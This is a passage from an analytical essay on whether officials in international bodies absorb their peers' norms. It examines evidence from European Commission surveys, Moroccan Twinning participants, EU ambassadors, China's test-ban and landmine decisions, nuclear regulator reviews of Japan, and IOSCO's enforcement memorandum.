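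Murdoch and colleagues conclude that international institutions do shape the values of their staff. Their design deals well with self-selection into the Commission, but they observed only that upheaval lowered support, and from this they infer that ordinary service had been raising it. Anger would also explain the drop. The Commission's political leaders, the College of Commissioners, imposed the changes, many staff regarded the splits as hostile, and one of the two questions asked whether the College should become the government of the EU. An official whose department the College had just broken up might well say no, whatever they had absorbed from colleagues over the years. Aggrieved staff may also have been more likely to fill in the second survey, which the researchers accept would exaggerate the effect.

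The reorganization seemed to affect women and late joiners most. Among women, attitude scores rose by 0.229 points in intact departments and fell by 0.393 in reorganized ones. Among officials who had joined after thirty, they rose by 0.178 and fell by 0.231. The changes among men and early joiners were smaller and not significant. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that women pay more attention to how colleagues see them, or value their posts more because they had to overcome greater obstacles to reach them. They think people who join young absorb the Commission's values more firmly, which fits Hooghe's finding about the same group.

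These comparisons rest on few people. Only about forty of the 165 were women, and if they were spread evenly, about ten worked in reorganized departments. A significant result for women and an insignificant one for men does not establish that the effects differ between them. Researchers usually want a difference to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as real. Going by the published estimates, the difference between the effects for women and men is about 1.2 times its standard error, and the difference between the effects for late and early joiners is about 0.7 times.

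### Whether the Commission studies conflict

Hooghe's numbers are quite close to those of the later study, although the two conclusions sound incompatible. Both studies used the same two questions, so each estimate can be expressed as a share of its scale. The last row assumes, as the study reports, that 26 percent of the matched officials worked in reorganized departments.

| Group | Points over six years | Share of the scale's range |
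|---|---|---|
| Hooghe, all senior officials | 0.08 out of 6 | 1.4% |
| Hooghe, those who joined before thirty | 0.46 out of 6 | 7.7% |
| Murdoch and colleagues, intact departments | 0.16 out of 4 | 4.0% |
| Murdoch and colleagues, all matched officials | 0.08 out of 4 | 1.9% |

The two estimates for all officials are almost the same, and both are small. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare them with. Hooghe asked why some officials are more supranational than others, and six years of service matters little compared with a childhood in Belgium. Murdoch and colleagues asked whether officials change at all after they join. Officials can change a little at work even if their outlook comes mainly from their upbringing.

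The matched officials had served for more than ten years on average, so the panel would have missed any change that happened soon after they joined. It also cannot show whether the officials held the Commission's norms as their own. Murdoch and colleagues say their results probably reflect a milder form of socialization, in which the new views depend on continued membership.

### Moroccan officials and their European colleagues

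EU officials and Council delegates come from democracies that belong to the EU. In *Transgovernmental Networks as an Apprenticeship in Democracy?*, Freyburg chose a setting where the foreign norms differed more from those at home. In the summer of 2008, she surveyed 150 officials in Morocco, then a stable authoritarian monarchy, about how public administration should work. They rated statements such as "A civil servant should make information available to anyone requesting it".

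Eighty-three of them, or 55.3 percent, had taken part in the EU's Twinning programme, in which experts from EU administrations work inside a partner country's ministry for up to two years. Most of the others worked in similar departments that had no Twinning project. For example, Freyburg compared the competition and prices department of one ministry with the treasury and external finance department of another. She distributed the questionnaires in person, and about 96 percent of the officials completed them.

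Twinning reduced self-selection among individual officials. *Planting the Seeds of Change Inside?* (Freyburg 2012) reports that nearly every official in a participating department joined at least one activity, so the participants were not just the enthusiasts. But the projects were not assigned to departments at random, and departments that hosted European advisers may have had more reform-minded staff or managers to begin with. Freyburg accounted for this as far as she could by controlling for rank, education, age and how politically sensitive each department's work was.

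Officials responded to eight statements describing democratic practices on a scale from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 8 to 40. Twinning participants scored 1.69 points higher than other officials with similar characteristics, or about a fifth of a point per statement. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap (p = 0.01). Freyburg also included three statements describing undemocratic practices and reversed their scores. With these added, totals could range from 11 to 55, the gap shrank to 1.31 points, and chance became a more plausible explanation (p = 0.14). On the three undemocratic statements alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

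Sixty-three of the officials had spent at least six months studying or working in a democracy, and 112 regularly followed foreign media. Neither group had more democratic attitudes than the other officials. Freyburg explains the contrast with Twinning using research on prejudice that goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that contact improves attitudes between groups most when people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of the authorities. Twinning came close to these conditions, because Moroccan and European officials worked on the same policy problems every day. One European project leader told her that the Moroccans regretted not being able to work in the same way outside the programme. Students abroad, however, may mix mainly with other foreigners, and people who follow foreign media can ignore whatever does not fit their views.

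This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how equal or cooperative the contact was. Twinning was also probably more recent than many of the stays abroad, so its influence may have had less time to fade. Even if Freyburg is right, the result applies to officials who share an office with foreign colleagues for months. Those who see them at a few committee meetings a year have much less chance to learn by working with them.

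The scale was not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, with a maximum of 1 and a common minimum standard of 0.7. Freyburg's eight democratic statements reached 0.62, the three undemocratic ones 0.30, and all eleven together 0.53. The undemocratic statements therefore hardly measured a common attitude, so the lack of a clear difference on them is weak evidence that Twinning left such attitudes unchanged. Poor reliability tends to blur differences, so it is unlikely to have created the gap of 1.69 points, but it makes it harder to tell what that gap measures.

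There was only one survey, so nobody knows what the participants thought before the Europeans arrived. Freyburg argues that self-selection is less of a worry in Morocco than in Brussels, because officials of an authoritarian state can be expected to start with undemocratic views. Her data cast some doubt on this. The average answer was above 4 out of 5 on each of the eight democratic statements, and even officials with no Twinning experience agreed strongly. Many may have already held such views, or known that agreeing with them would sound modern.

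Some participants may have given the answers they thought Europeans would approve of. Survey researchers usually treat this as an error to remove, but Freyburg counts it as part of socialization. An official must learn which answer is approved before giving it, and Freyburg thinks the participants learned this through contact with European colleagues. She accepts role playing as a result of socialization, even without internalization.

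Freyburg's results fit role playing fairly well. Participants were more willing than non-participants to endorse democratic statements, but not clearly more willing to reject undemocratic ones, such as the idea that a superior's approval makes a decision correct. Freyburg suggests that some officials were caught between their own administration's idea of proper conduct and that of their European colleagues. If they were playing a role, they would probably have stopped once the advisers had gone home and only their Moroccan superiors were watching. A second survey of the same departments, a year or two after the projects ended, could have tested this.

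## How diplomats and nuclear safety officials act to keep their standing

Officials risk nothing by answering a survey. Their conduct in a negotiation or a safety review is better evidence of socialization, because pleasing foreign colleagues there can get them into trouble with their own government. EU ambassadors, Chinese arms control diplomats and nuclear regulators have all faced a choice between the two, in settings where their peers had few formal powers over them.

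### The ambassadors' committee in Brussels

COREPER, the committee of EU ambassadors and their deputies, prepares the meetings at which ministers adopt EU laws. It cannot formally decide anything, but ministers pass much of what it agrees without discussion. Lewis conducted 118 interviews there between 1996 and 2003, 31 of them with ambassadors and deputies. Members meet every week and stay for five years on average. Their meetings are unusually private. Experts from the national ministries are not allowed to attend, and the ambassadors settle the hardest problems at lunches without interpreters or note-takers.

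Lewis found several unwritten norms in the committee. Under the norm of mutual responsiveness, members try to understand one another's difficulties at home, and the group judges whether a request for special treatment deserves support. The consensus norm discourages members from pushing for a vote, even when a majority would be enough. Members also return favours over time, speak frankly in private and drop objections that have convinced nobody.

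A delegate who ignores these norms loses influence. Participants told Lewis that delegates who simply read out their instructions were sure to be left out of the discussion. Newcomers took a while to learn this, and one deputy recalled seeing colleagues as opponents at first. Delegates who had learned it could do well even if they came from a small country, because others listened to good arguments.

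The norms also affect how ambassadors deal with their own governments. An ambassador who thinks his instructions are hopeless may ask colleagues to attack his position, so that he can show his capital a "black eye" and request new instructions. One ambassador told Lewis that the group sometimes exaggerated its opposition for this purpose. Dietrich von Kyaw, the German ambassador, joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor (*Verräter*) instead of the permanent representative (*Vertreter*).

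Lewis's main case is a 1994 directive that allowed EU citizens to vote and stand in local elections wherever in the Union they lived. Governments had to adopt it unanimously, and the Maastricht Treaty had set a deadline of 31 December. Six governments wanted exceptions, and three of them, Denmark, Greece and Austria, got none. Luxembourg, where citizens of other EU countries made up nearly 30 percent of the electorate, got one easily. Belgium got a limited one because the new voters could upset the balance between its language communities. France kept foreigners out of local posts that help choose its senators, but failed to get a 20 percent cap on their share of council seats where they made up more than 20 percent of voters.

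Nobody replied when the Austrian ambassador first made his request. When he asked again and wanted to know the logical argument against his case, von Kyaw, who was in the chair, answered sharply that he did not have to explain it. Austria did not ask again. The French ambassador, by contrast, came to accept both the principle of equal treatment and the Belgian request, according to Lewis, and then persuaded his superiors in Paris to give up the cap on seats.

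Lewis argues that ordinary bargaining can't explain this outcome, because governments with a veto gave up their demands without threatening to use it. But the countries that opposed exceptions also had a veto, and Germany, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Britain all objected to the French cap. If France had held out, it would probably have ended up with no directive and a missed deadline. Austria had no veto, because it joined the EU in January 1995, after the directive was adopted. The treaty allowed exceptions only where a country's specific problems warranted them, so ambassadors who demanded a good justification were partly applying the law. Smith and Maillard warn that researchers studying socialization in the Council can lose sight of how much it helps to explain EU decisions. In this case, the decision might have been much the same without socialization.

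The ambassadors' dealings with their capitals are better evidence. When the French ambassador telephoned his foreign minister, he argued for the group's position even though his colleagues could not listen in, which suggests that he had been persuaded. However, his colleagues would soon have learned whether Paris had dropped its demand, so he may also have been protecting his standing with them. The interviews that Lewis cites on the ambassador's change of mind took place in 1997 and 2000, when participants may have misremembered a compromise as a real change of mind.

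The other three situations fit acculturation somewhat better. Each newcomer must learn the norms afresh, although Lewis did not follow ambassadors into later jobs to see whether they kept them. Breaking a norm carries no fine, but an ambassador whom colleagues ignore gains less for their government, so calculation plays a part, as Lewis acknowledges. There is no clear case of the group changing its view. Lewis expects harder bargaining to return if the committee loses its privacy or its wide range of business, and he found that British ambassadors followed the norms selectively when their government objected to a policy on principle. Acculturation, mostly through role playing and status-seeking, best explains the committee's daily habits. A few members were probably also persuaded by Belgium's argument.

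### British and Danish officials with an opt-out

Mutual responsiveness is awkward for officials whose country has refused to take part. In the 1990s, Britain and Denmark obtained opt-outs from the euro and from much EU cooperation on borders, asylum and justice. *Opting Out of an Ever Closer Union* (Adler-Nissen 2011) draws on 123 interviews with officials from these two countries, eleven others and the EU institutions to examine how British and Danish officials handled this. Adler-Nissen's later book, *Opting Out of the European Union*, describes the opt-out as a stigma that national representatives have to manage.

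Danish and British officials kept their standing partly through how they explained their countries' EU opt-outs. Danish politicians told voters that the opt-outs protected national sovereignty, while Danish officials in Brussels called them temporary measures or minor technical problems and said they were waiting for the right moment to hold a referendum. British officials attributed their country's absence from the Schengen area, which has no internal border checks, to the practical circumstances of an island, and always added that Britain did not want to hold the others back.

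Officials also took part wherever they could. Britain could join justice measures one by one, and a Cabinet Office official told Adler-Nissen that the ideal was to opt in from the beginning and the worst case was not to opt in at all. Denmark had no such choice, so its government asked the European Commission for parallel agreements that would apply particular EU laws to Denmark. The Commission treated these agreements as exceptional and transitional, and said that in the long run Denmark should give up its opt-out.

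Adler-Nissen attributes this conduct to a shared assumption among officials in Brussels that European integration must keep moving forward. She calls this assumption *doxa*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for beliefs that people in a given setting take so much for granted that they never argue about them. A young British diplomat told her that "Brussels does something to you" and described seeing the other countries' officials as colleagues.

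Much of the same conduct also had practical benefits. Police forces gain from exchanging information with their neighbours, and a country that is present when others draft a law can influence it. Adler-Nissen notes that Denmark followed the European Central Bank's policy to the letter, but Denmark had already tied its currency to the German mark in 1982, long before it had an opt-out to make up for. The Euro Preparations Unit, which the British Treasury set up in 1997, is a better example of concern for standing. Treasury officials admitted to Adler-Nissen that it was essentially window dressing, meant to send the right signals to Brussels. Even so, the government wanted credibility in Brussels partly for the influence it brings.

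The four situations suggest a mixture of acculturation and material interest. Officials in Brussels described the opt-outs differently from ministers at home, so the audience mattered. The cooperation did not depend on the audience, because Britain and Denmark accepted binding laws that applied whether or not anyone was watching. A change of post also seems to have made little difference, since successive governments and their officials followed much the same course. This suggests a standing national interest, or a norm that each new official learned on arrival.

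The third situation, in which the material benefits disappear, is hard to imagine because access to EU policy was the main thing at stake. As for the fourth, the EU's attachment to further integration did not reverse during the period Adler-Nissen studied. The officials' assurances could do little to bind anyone else. In December 2015, Danish voters refused to replace the justice opt-out with a British-style right to opt in, so the "temporary" measure stayed.

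### China and the nuclear test ban

Ambassadors in Brussels share a dense body of law and decades of cooperation. Chinese arms control diplomats in the 1990s had much less in common with their foreign counterparts, and the agreements under discussion limited weapons that their own military wanted. This made China a hard test of Johnston's question of whether social pressure can lead a government to act against its material power interests.

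The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) recounts that China conducted one or two tests a year during the talks. France stopped testing in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing. China carried out its last test that July, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty on 24 September.

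China accepted a military disadvantage when it signed the nuclear test ban. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China only 45, so the ban froze a large American lead in the knowledge needed to design warheads. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China's military scientists had deep reservations. China had previously signed nuclear agreements that did not constrain its own arsenal, but this one did.

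Johnston reaches his explanation by elimination. He first argues that the treaty did not serve China's military interests well enough to explain why it signed. He then finds no side payments or threats of sanctions large enough to have changed China's decision. He also rules out persuasion. If Chinese leaders had come to think that the ban made China safer, they should have based their case for signing on a new view of security, but the military objections remained and the arguments for signing were mostly about China's image. Johnston concludes that China signed because of social influence. In his account, its leaders wanted approval as a responsible major power and feared condemnation if they stayed out.

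Johnston may have missed an explanation when ruling out alternatives, so he also needs direct evidence. He draws on interviews and Chinese writings in which officials and specialists described the treaty as a great international trend and said that China felt psychological pressure to join it. Developing countries mattered especially, because China claimed to speak for them and most of them wanted the ban. The timing also fits, because China gave up its most unpopular demands late in the talks, when it was increasingly isolated. These included a right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions for purposes such as engineering.

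Diplomats have a reason to stress the role of image in China's decision to sign the CTBT, because a foreign ministry gains influence over the armed forces when image matters. But admitting to pressure is unflattering, and an official who only wanted to make China look good would more likely have said that it signed on principle. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford's CISAC, mostly does say this, praising China's "serious and responsible attitude" and its consistent support for disarmament. Yet even this sympathetic report adds that China was also moved to sign by a desire to meet "the trend of the modern world".

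The CISAC report gives other reasons for China's decision to sign. China already had a nuclear force that it considered effective for self-defence, and it wanted a peaceful environment so it could concentrate on economic growth. It had also continued testing until it was ready to stop, which made signing less of a sacrifice. Gill and Medeiros agree that image was important but add that China may have expected some long-term gains in security relative to other countries.

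They also describe a material incentive that complicates Johnston's case. Japan suspended grant aid after China's test in May 1995 and froze it for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid further cuts. After the test in July 1996, Japan considered stopping its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but did not. Once China announced its moratorium and signed the treaty, the two governments began talks on a loan package of about $5.3 billion. Japan agreed to restore the grants in March 1997.

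Japan's pressure had little immediate effect, as China tested again in August 1995 and twice in the summer of 1996. The loans were worth more than the grants, and Chinese leaders could reasonably have worried about losing them even without an explicit threat. Material incentives therefore can't be ruled out, but they were probably too small to have produced the signature alone, since China had kept testing through the first round of penalties.

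Signing the treaty also committed China to less than it seemed to. The treaty can take effect only after every state on a list of nuclear-capable countries has ratified it, and China had insisted on a condition of this kind. Two decades later, eight of these states, including China and the United States, had still not ratified it, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

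### Landmines and military openness

Johnston's other arms control case of this kind is the landmines protocol of May 1996, which tightened an older agreement on conventional weapons. It restricted mines that deminers cannot detect and required some types to destroy or deactivate themselves. China had large stocks of older mines and saw them as a cheap defence for its long land borders. Its delegation resisted stricter rules at first, then accepted the protocol as criticism of landmines grew. Johnston again finds that the material rewards were too small to explain the change, and he finds no sign that the Chinese military had come to see mines as less useful.

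China still refused to join the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The United States, Russia and India also stayed out, so China was not alone among major military powers in refusing. The protocol gave members up to nine years to meet some of its technical requirements, and China used this allowance. Social pressure seems to have moved China only as far as the position that comparable countries accepted.

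Governments can also relieve social pressure by designing a face-saving compromise. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* argues from Cold War negotiations on conventional arms that they may do this when they are pressed to create an institution but continue to disagree about its merits. The landmines protocol arguably served this purpose for several military powers in 1996, because it let them show a response to the suffering that mines caused without giving up the weapon. If so, China's acceptance is good evidence that its leaders cared about criticism but weak evidence that they had accepted the norm behind the protocol.

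China's first policy paper on arms control is a smaller example. In August 1995 a regional security forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and Gill and Medeiros note that China issued a 34-page document about three months later. Most of its contents were already public. China also reported its arms trade to a United Nations register every year, but stopped in protest when the United States listed its own military exports to Taiwan. Beijing was willing to be a little more open to satisfy its neighbours, but the dispute over Taiwan mattered more to it than reporting every year.

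The landmines case is more informative than the test ban about the first of the four situations, where nobody can see what officials do. A global network of sensors makes a large nuclear explosion very hard to hide, so China's restraint is weak evidence of its convictions. Very small explosions are harder to detect, and the US government has raised concerns about activity at China's test site. Foreign governments cannot easily count Chinese mines, so officials who cared only about appearances would have had little reason to replace them quickly. The nine-year delay is consistent with that motive, though cost would also explain it.

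China's restraint on testing outlasted the diplomats who negotiated the treaty. Nothing suggests that their successors had to be persuaded individually, probably because top leaders had made the decision and a new test would have embarrassed any of them. China did not resume testing when Japan restored its aid, but this is weak evidence that penalties didn't matter, because a new test could have brought them back. China's peers partly changed their position in 1999, when the US Senate refused to approve the test ban, and China has not ratified it either. Following the Americans fits acculturation, although any cautious military power might wait for its main rival to ratify first.

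Status-seeking is the best single explanation of both signatures, though material pressure probably helped with the test ban. However, the people who cared about China's standing were mainly its leaders, and they worried about the country's reputation. Johnston's cases therefore provide less evidence about whether a diplomat in Geneva changed his conduct to keep the other delegates' respect. They do support the broader claim that a government may accept some military disadvantage to avoid being alone.

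### How nuclear regulators review one another

Nuclear safety officials deal less with rivalry between states than diplomats do. They share a technical profession, and a serious accident in one country damages the industry everywhere, so each has a practical reason to care how the others regulate. Governments built on this shared interest after the Chernobyl disaster by adopting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. The treaty is binding but has no inspectors or penalties. Its supporters call it an "incentive convention" because it relies on regular meetings among members.

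The review normally runs on a three-year cycle. Each country writes a report on its own nuclear safety and sends it to the other members several months before the meeting. They submit written questions, which the country answers. At the meeting in Vienna, members divide into groups that mix countries with large and small nuclear industries. An official presents the national report to the group and takes further questions. The group then records what the country does well and which problems it still has to solve. The country's next report should explain what it has done about those problems. The debates are confidential, so officials feel pressure from colleagues in the room and hardly any from the press.

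The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also organizes closer reviews of national regulators, but only when a government asks for one. The regulator first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. A team of IAEA staff and senior regulators from other countries then visits, interviews officials and usually watches some inspections. The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of the standards, suggests other improvements and praises good practices. A follow-up team can return a few years later to check progress if the government invites it.

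The US Government Accountability Office surveyed the convention's members for a 2010 report, and most of those who replied said that writing the national report and taking part in the peer review were useful. This is limited evidence of peer pressure, because an agency can learn a lot by examining itself or hearing how others solved a problem, without anyone fearing embarrassment. The officials who replied were also judging a process they ran themselves.

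The pressure may be mild for several reasons. Reviewers gain little from being harsh, since they may be reviewed themselves next year, perhaps by the same colleagues. The group also relies heavily on a report the country wrote about itself. Reviewers on an IAEA mission see more, but they are guests of the regulator and want other governments to keep inviting them.

### What the 2007 review of Japan's regulator changed

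Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to separate regulation from promotion effectively. An IAEA team reviewed NISA in June 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

The team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. It judged that NISA was in effect independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that advised the government and wrote safety guides. The team also suggested that NISA keep developing a systematic approach to accidents more severe than those a plant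 is designed to withstand.

Little changed before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. NISA stayed inside the ministry, its division of work with the commission remained unclear, and measures against severe accidents were still largely voluntary for power companies. No follow-up mission took place. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the plant, and three reactors melted down. In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government admitted that responsibilities had been unclear and promised to separate NISA from the ministry. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012.

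Following the advice might not have prevented the accident, because the team had reviewed the regulator and had not examined whether each plant could survive a large tsunami. NISA did not clearly defy its peers either, because on the most important question they had told it that the existing arrangement was acceptable in practice. Of the steps that lead from contact to government conduct, pressure on the official failed first, because foreign regulators saw the problem but described it too gently to shame NISA.

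NISA's conduct when its peers weren't watching suggests that stronger criticism might not have been enough either. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission planned to revise Japan's emergency guidelines to match new IAEA standards, which called for a zone around each plant that people would leave immediately in a serious accident. NISA objected that the change would alarm residents, and the commission left the zone out. The exchange became public only in March 2012. NISA invited foreign reviewers the following year and kept sending representatives to the meetings in Vienna, but an agency persuaded of the standards would also have supported them in private.

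The remaining situations support the same conclusion. NISA's staff rotated between the agency and other parts of the ministry, so their next posts depended on colleagues in Tokyo, and they had little time to develop any loyalty to foreign regulators. Ignoring the team's advice carried no material penalty, and compliance was low, which rules out effective coercion from abroad but also suggests that acculturation was weak. Japan changed a great deal after the accident, and peers' expectations became stricter, but the accident itself was reason enough to change. Acculturation best explains the ceremonial parts of the process, such as writing reports and hosting reviewers. The substance of regulation was decoupled from these activities, and domestic interests determined what NISA actually did.

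A second IAEA team reviewed the new authority in January 2016 and recommended that Japan improve its inspections of nuclear plants, partly by changing the law to give inspectors more freedom. Parliament passed an amendment in April 2017, and the new inspection system began in 2020. The IAEA had used much the same kind of review in 2007, but by 2016 the regulator no longer belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and few Japanese politicians wanted to defend weak inspections.

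## Whether securities regulators adopt standards because their peers have

Researchers can study peer influence across many securities regulators by checking whether agencies signed IOSCO's multilateral memorandum sooner when the foreign agencies they dealt with had already signed. The ambassadors in Brussels and the nuclear regulators in Tokyo are individual cases, so they can't show how often foreign peers sway an agency.

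### What a regulator must do to sign

IOSCO's members had long helped one another with investigations, mostly under agreements between pairs of agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists had used the financial markets. IOSCO formed a project team that October, and by May 2002 its members had endorsed a common agreement.

IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) sets out what signatories can ask of each other. If the Portuguese regulator suspects someone of insider trading through an account abroad, for example, it can ask the foreign regulator for records of the trades, records of the money that moved through the bank and brokerage accounts, the names of the people who really own the companies involved, and a witness statement. The foreign regulator can't refuse because the conduct would be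 legal in its own country. It can refuse if helping would break domestic law or harm an essential national interest, but it must give its reasons.

The memorandum is not legally binding, yet it is harder to join than most soft-law arrangements. An applicant answers a questionnaire about its legal powers and attaches the relevant laws. Enforcement specialists from other member agencies check the answers, and a committee of IOSCO chairmen decides. The specialists assess only what the law allows, not how helpful the agency has been in practice. An agency that lacks the required powers can promise to seek them and go on a separate list, Appendix B, until it has them.

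Many agencies needed a new statute before they could sign the memorandum. Signatories declare that no secrecy law should prevent them from collecting or passing on the information, and an agency whose country has such a law can only press its parliament to change it. Austin, in *The Power and Influence of IOSCO in Formulating and Enforcing Securities Regulations*, credits the memorandum with changing the law in Switzerland, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, all once known for banking secrecy. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that a government has changed its conduct, and much better evidence than a notice on a regulator's website.

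Silvers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became much more likely to act against US-listed foreign firms once their home country had signed the memorandum. Agreements between the SEC and a single foreign regulator made no discernible difference. A government that signs therefore exposes some of its own companies to American enforcement, which gives those companies a reason to lobby against signing.

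### Separating influence from the choice of partners

Some regulators signed in the first year, while Argentina's did not sign until 2014. Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019) tried to explain why some signed earlier than others in *Network relationships and standard adoption*. They followed 104 regulators from 2002, when 7 had signed, to 2015, when 101 had.

They counted two regulators as partners if the two had a bilateral memorandum with each other, because negotiating one takes a good deal of contact. They found these memoranda on regulators' websites and in annual reports and press releases. If only one side mentioned a memorandum, they looked for the text and didn't count the pair as partners if they couldn't find it. The average regulator had about 6 partners in 2002 and nearly 13 in 2015.

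Bilateral memoranda are a reasonable measure of contact between agencies but a poor measure of contact between people. The study counts two agencies as partners in every year after they sign one, even if the officials who negotiated it have retired and no one has been in touch since. Its data can show that agencies follow their partners, but not whether any official came to care what foreign colleagues thought.

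The main strength of van der Heijden and Schalk's study is how it deals with the choice of partners. If signatories of the multilateral memorandum mostly have other signatories as partners, they may have influenced one another, or they may have looked for partners who had already signed. To separate the two, the study uses a statistical model that treats the years as a long series of small decisions, in which a regulator may agree a bilateral memorandum with a new partner or sign the multilateral one. The model includes a tendency to sign when a larger share of one's partners has signed, and a tendency to choose partners according to whether they have signed. A computer simulates many histories and adjusts the strength of each tendency until the simulated histories resemble the real one. Because the model estimates both tendencies together, its estimate of influence should not include the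 effect of a preference for signatories as partners.

From 2002 to 2007, regulators were less likely to form new bilateral ties with agencies that had signed the multilateral memorandum, probably because it made a bilateral one unnecessary. Their choice of partners therefore can't explain why signatures clustered among partners in those years.

The model is less able to separate peer influence from causes that partners share. Regulators were more likely to become partners if they had similar administrative traditions or sat on the same IOSCO working groups. If a development bank paid for new securities laws in several neighbouring countries, their regulators would sign at about the same time and would appear to have influenced one another. Van der Heijden and Schalk controlled for EU membership, the size of the economy and the regulator's independence when they estimated the rate of signing,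 but they used region and administrative tradition only to explain who became partners.

### How much the partners' signatures mattered

The model's exposure coefficient measures how strongly a regulator's rate of signing depends on the share of its partners that have signed. The coefficient is 2.117 in the first period and 3.328 in the second. An increase of 0.3 in the share, which runs from 0 to 1, therefore multiplies the rate of signing by about 1.9 in the first period (*e*<sup>0.3 × 2.117</sup>) and about 2.7 in the second (*e*<sup>0.3 × 3.328</sup>).

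| Period | New signatories | Exposure coefficient (standard error) | Effect of a 0.3 rise on the rate of signing | 95 percent range of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–07 | 36 | 2.117 (0.954) | × 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| 2007–11 | 33 | 3.328 (1.292) | × 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| 2011–15 | 25 | −1.402 (0.841) | × 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

For a regulator with seven partners, about the average in 2004, two of them signing would mean a rise of roughly 0.3. If 5 in 100 such regulators would otherwise have signed within a year, about 9 in 100 would do so at the first period's rate and about 13 in 100 at the second period's. These effects are substantial, but their ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, are wide because few regulators signed in each period. The third period differs clearly from the first two, which do not differ clearly from each other.

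Van der Heijden and Schalk also tested whether well-connected partners mattered more than others. They reasoned that if powerful agencies push a standard on weaker ones, a regulator should be quicker to sign when the partners that have signed are well connected. They found no such effect in the first two periods, when the coefficients of −0.005 and −0.022 were too small to distinguish from zero. For the third period they could run only a simpler test, and again found no evidence that well-connected partners mattered more. They conclude that regulators learned from their peers or copied them, and that power mattered less.

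The evidence that power does not explain adoption is weaker than the evidence that partners' adoption does. The test measures connections by the number of bilateral memoranda, so a small financial centre's regulator with forty memoranda scores higher than a huge market's regulator with ten. The regulator of a huge market can also put pressure on countries with which it has no memorandum.

The sample may also exaggerate the influence of partners. All 104 regulators in it had signed by 2016, when van der Heijden and Schalk collected their data, so the study explains when regulators signed but not why others never did. The sample excludes any regulators that never signed even though most of their partners had, and such cases would be evidence against peer influence.

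### Deadlines, a watch list and lost votes

In 2005 IOSCO itself made signing the memorandum a condition for new members and set existing members a deadline of 1 January 2010, which many missed. Regulators in emerging markets had told IOSCO in 2007 that they mostly favoured the memorandum but struggled with the application and the legal requirements. Some saw no need for it because they had little cross-border business or were content with their existing arrangements.

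In 2010 IOSCO moved the deadline to 1 January 2013, offered more technical help and decided to publish the names of members that had not applied. According to IOSCO (2014), it published the list of non-signatories on 28 February 2013, with a note of each member's progress. From 30 September 2013 these members could not nominate anyone for leadership posts, and those already holding them had to step down from March 2014. IOSCO suspended the non-signatories from its policy committees at the end of June 2014 and from voting at the end of September.

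Some regulators added their own penalties. Austin reports that India began to require foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country whose regulator had signed either the multilateral memorandum or a bilateral one with India. Hong Kong required overseas companies seeking a listing to come from places with adequate arrangements for regulatory cooperation. A government that had ignored its regulator's embarrassment might respond when its investors could no longer buy Indian shares.

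After 2003, new signatories peaked in 2009, with 14, and in 2012, with 15, both times just before a deadline. Only ten more regulators in the sample signed in the next three years, when the list and the suspensions were in force, although only 13 had yet to sign by then. This suggests that the deadlines and the threat of penalties led more regulators to sign than the penalties themselves did. It also complicates the result for the second period, because both partners and a deadline were influencing regulators in 2009. But the deadline was the same for everyone, so it can't by itself explain why regulators with more signatory partners signed first.

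The same reasoning helps explain why the influence of partners disappears after 2011. The model detects influence by comparing regulators whose partners had signed with those whose partners had not. When IOSCO threatened every non-signatory with the same list and the same loss of votes, regulators had reason to sign regardless of what their partners had done. Van der Heijden and Schalk offer this explanation and add that such measures probably work only once many members have signed.

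Another likely reason is that the regulators that had not yet signed were unusual. By the end of 2011, 73 percent of the sample had signed. If nearly all of an agency's partners had signed and it had not, it probably faced some special obstacle, such as a secrecy law with powerful defenders. Such agencies would sign slowly, so having many signatory partners would appear to make no difference or even to delay signing. Imprecision is a less likely reason, because the coefficient for the third period has the smallest standard error of the three.

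Officials may still have cared about their standing after 2011. A public list of non-signatories shames an agency before the whole membership, and an official may dread that more than lagging behind a few partners that have signed. The model would not detect this effect because the list exposed all non-signatories alike. Losing a committee seat is harder to classify as acculturation or coercion, because officials probably minded both the humiliation and the loss of a say over rules that affect their markets.

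Despite pressure from IOSCO, 21 members had still not signed when Austin wrote. Twenty of them had taken some steps towards signing, but Venezuela had not even promised to seek the necessary powers. Others have joined since, including the Financial Services Commission of Belize in 2026, as Mondo Visione reported.

### Why learning and concern for standing look alike

Before 2011, partners could have influenced a regulator in several ways. A partner that has been through the screening can explain which clauses the specialists reject, share its draft statute, and report whether foreign requests have swamped its staff. Van der Heijden and Schalk call this learning, and it includes practical help as well as persuasion. An agency may also sign because its partners have and it dislikes being the exception, which they call emulation. Both make a regulator more likely to sign as more of its partners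 do, so the exposure coefficient combines their effects.

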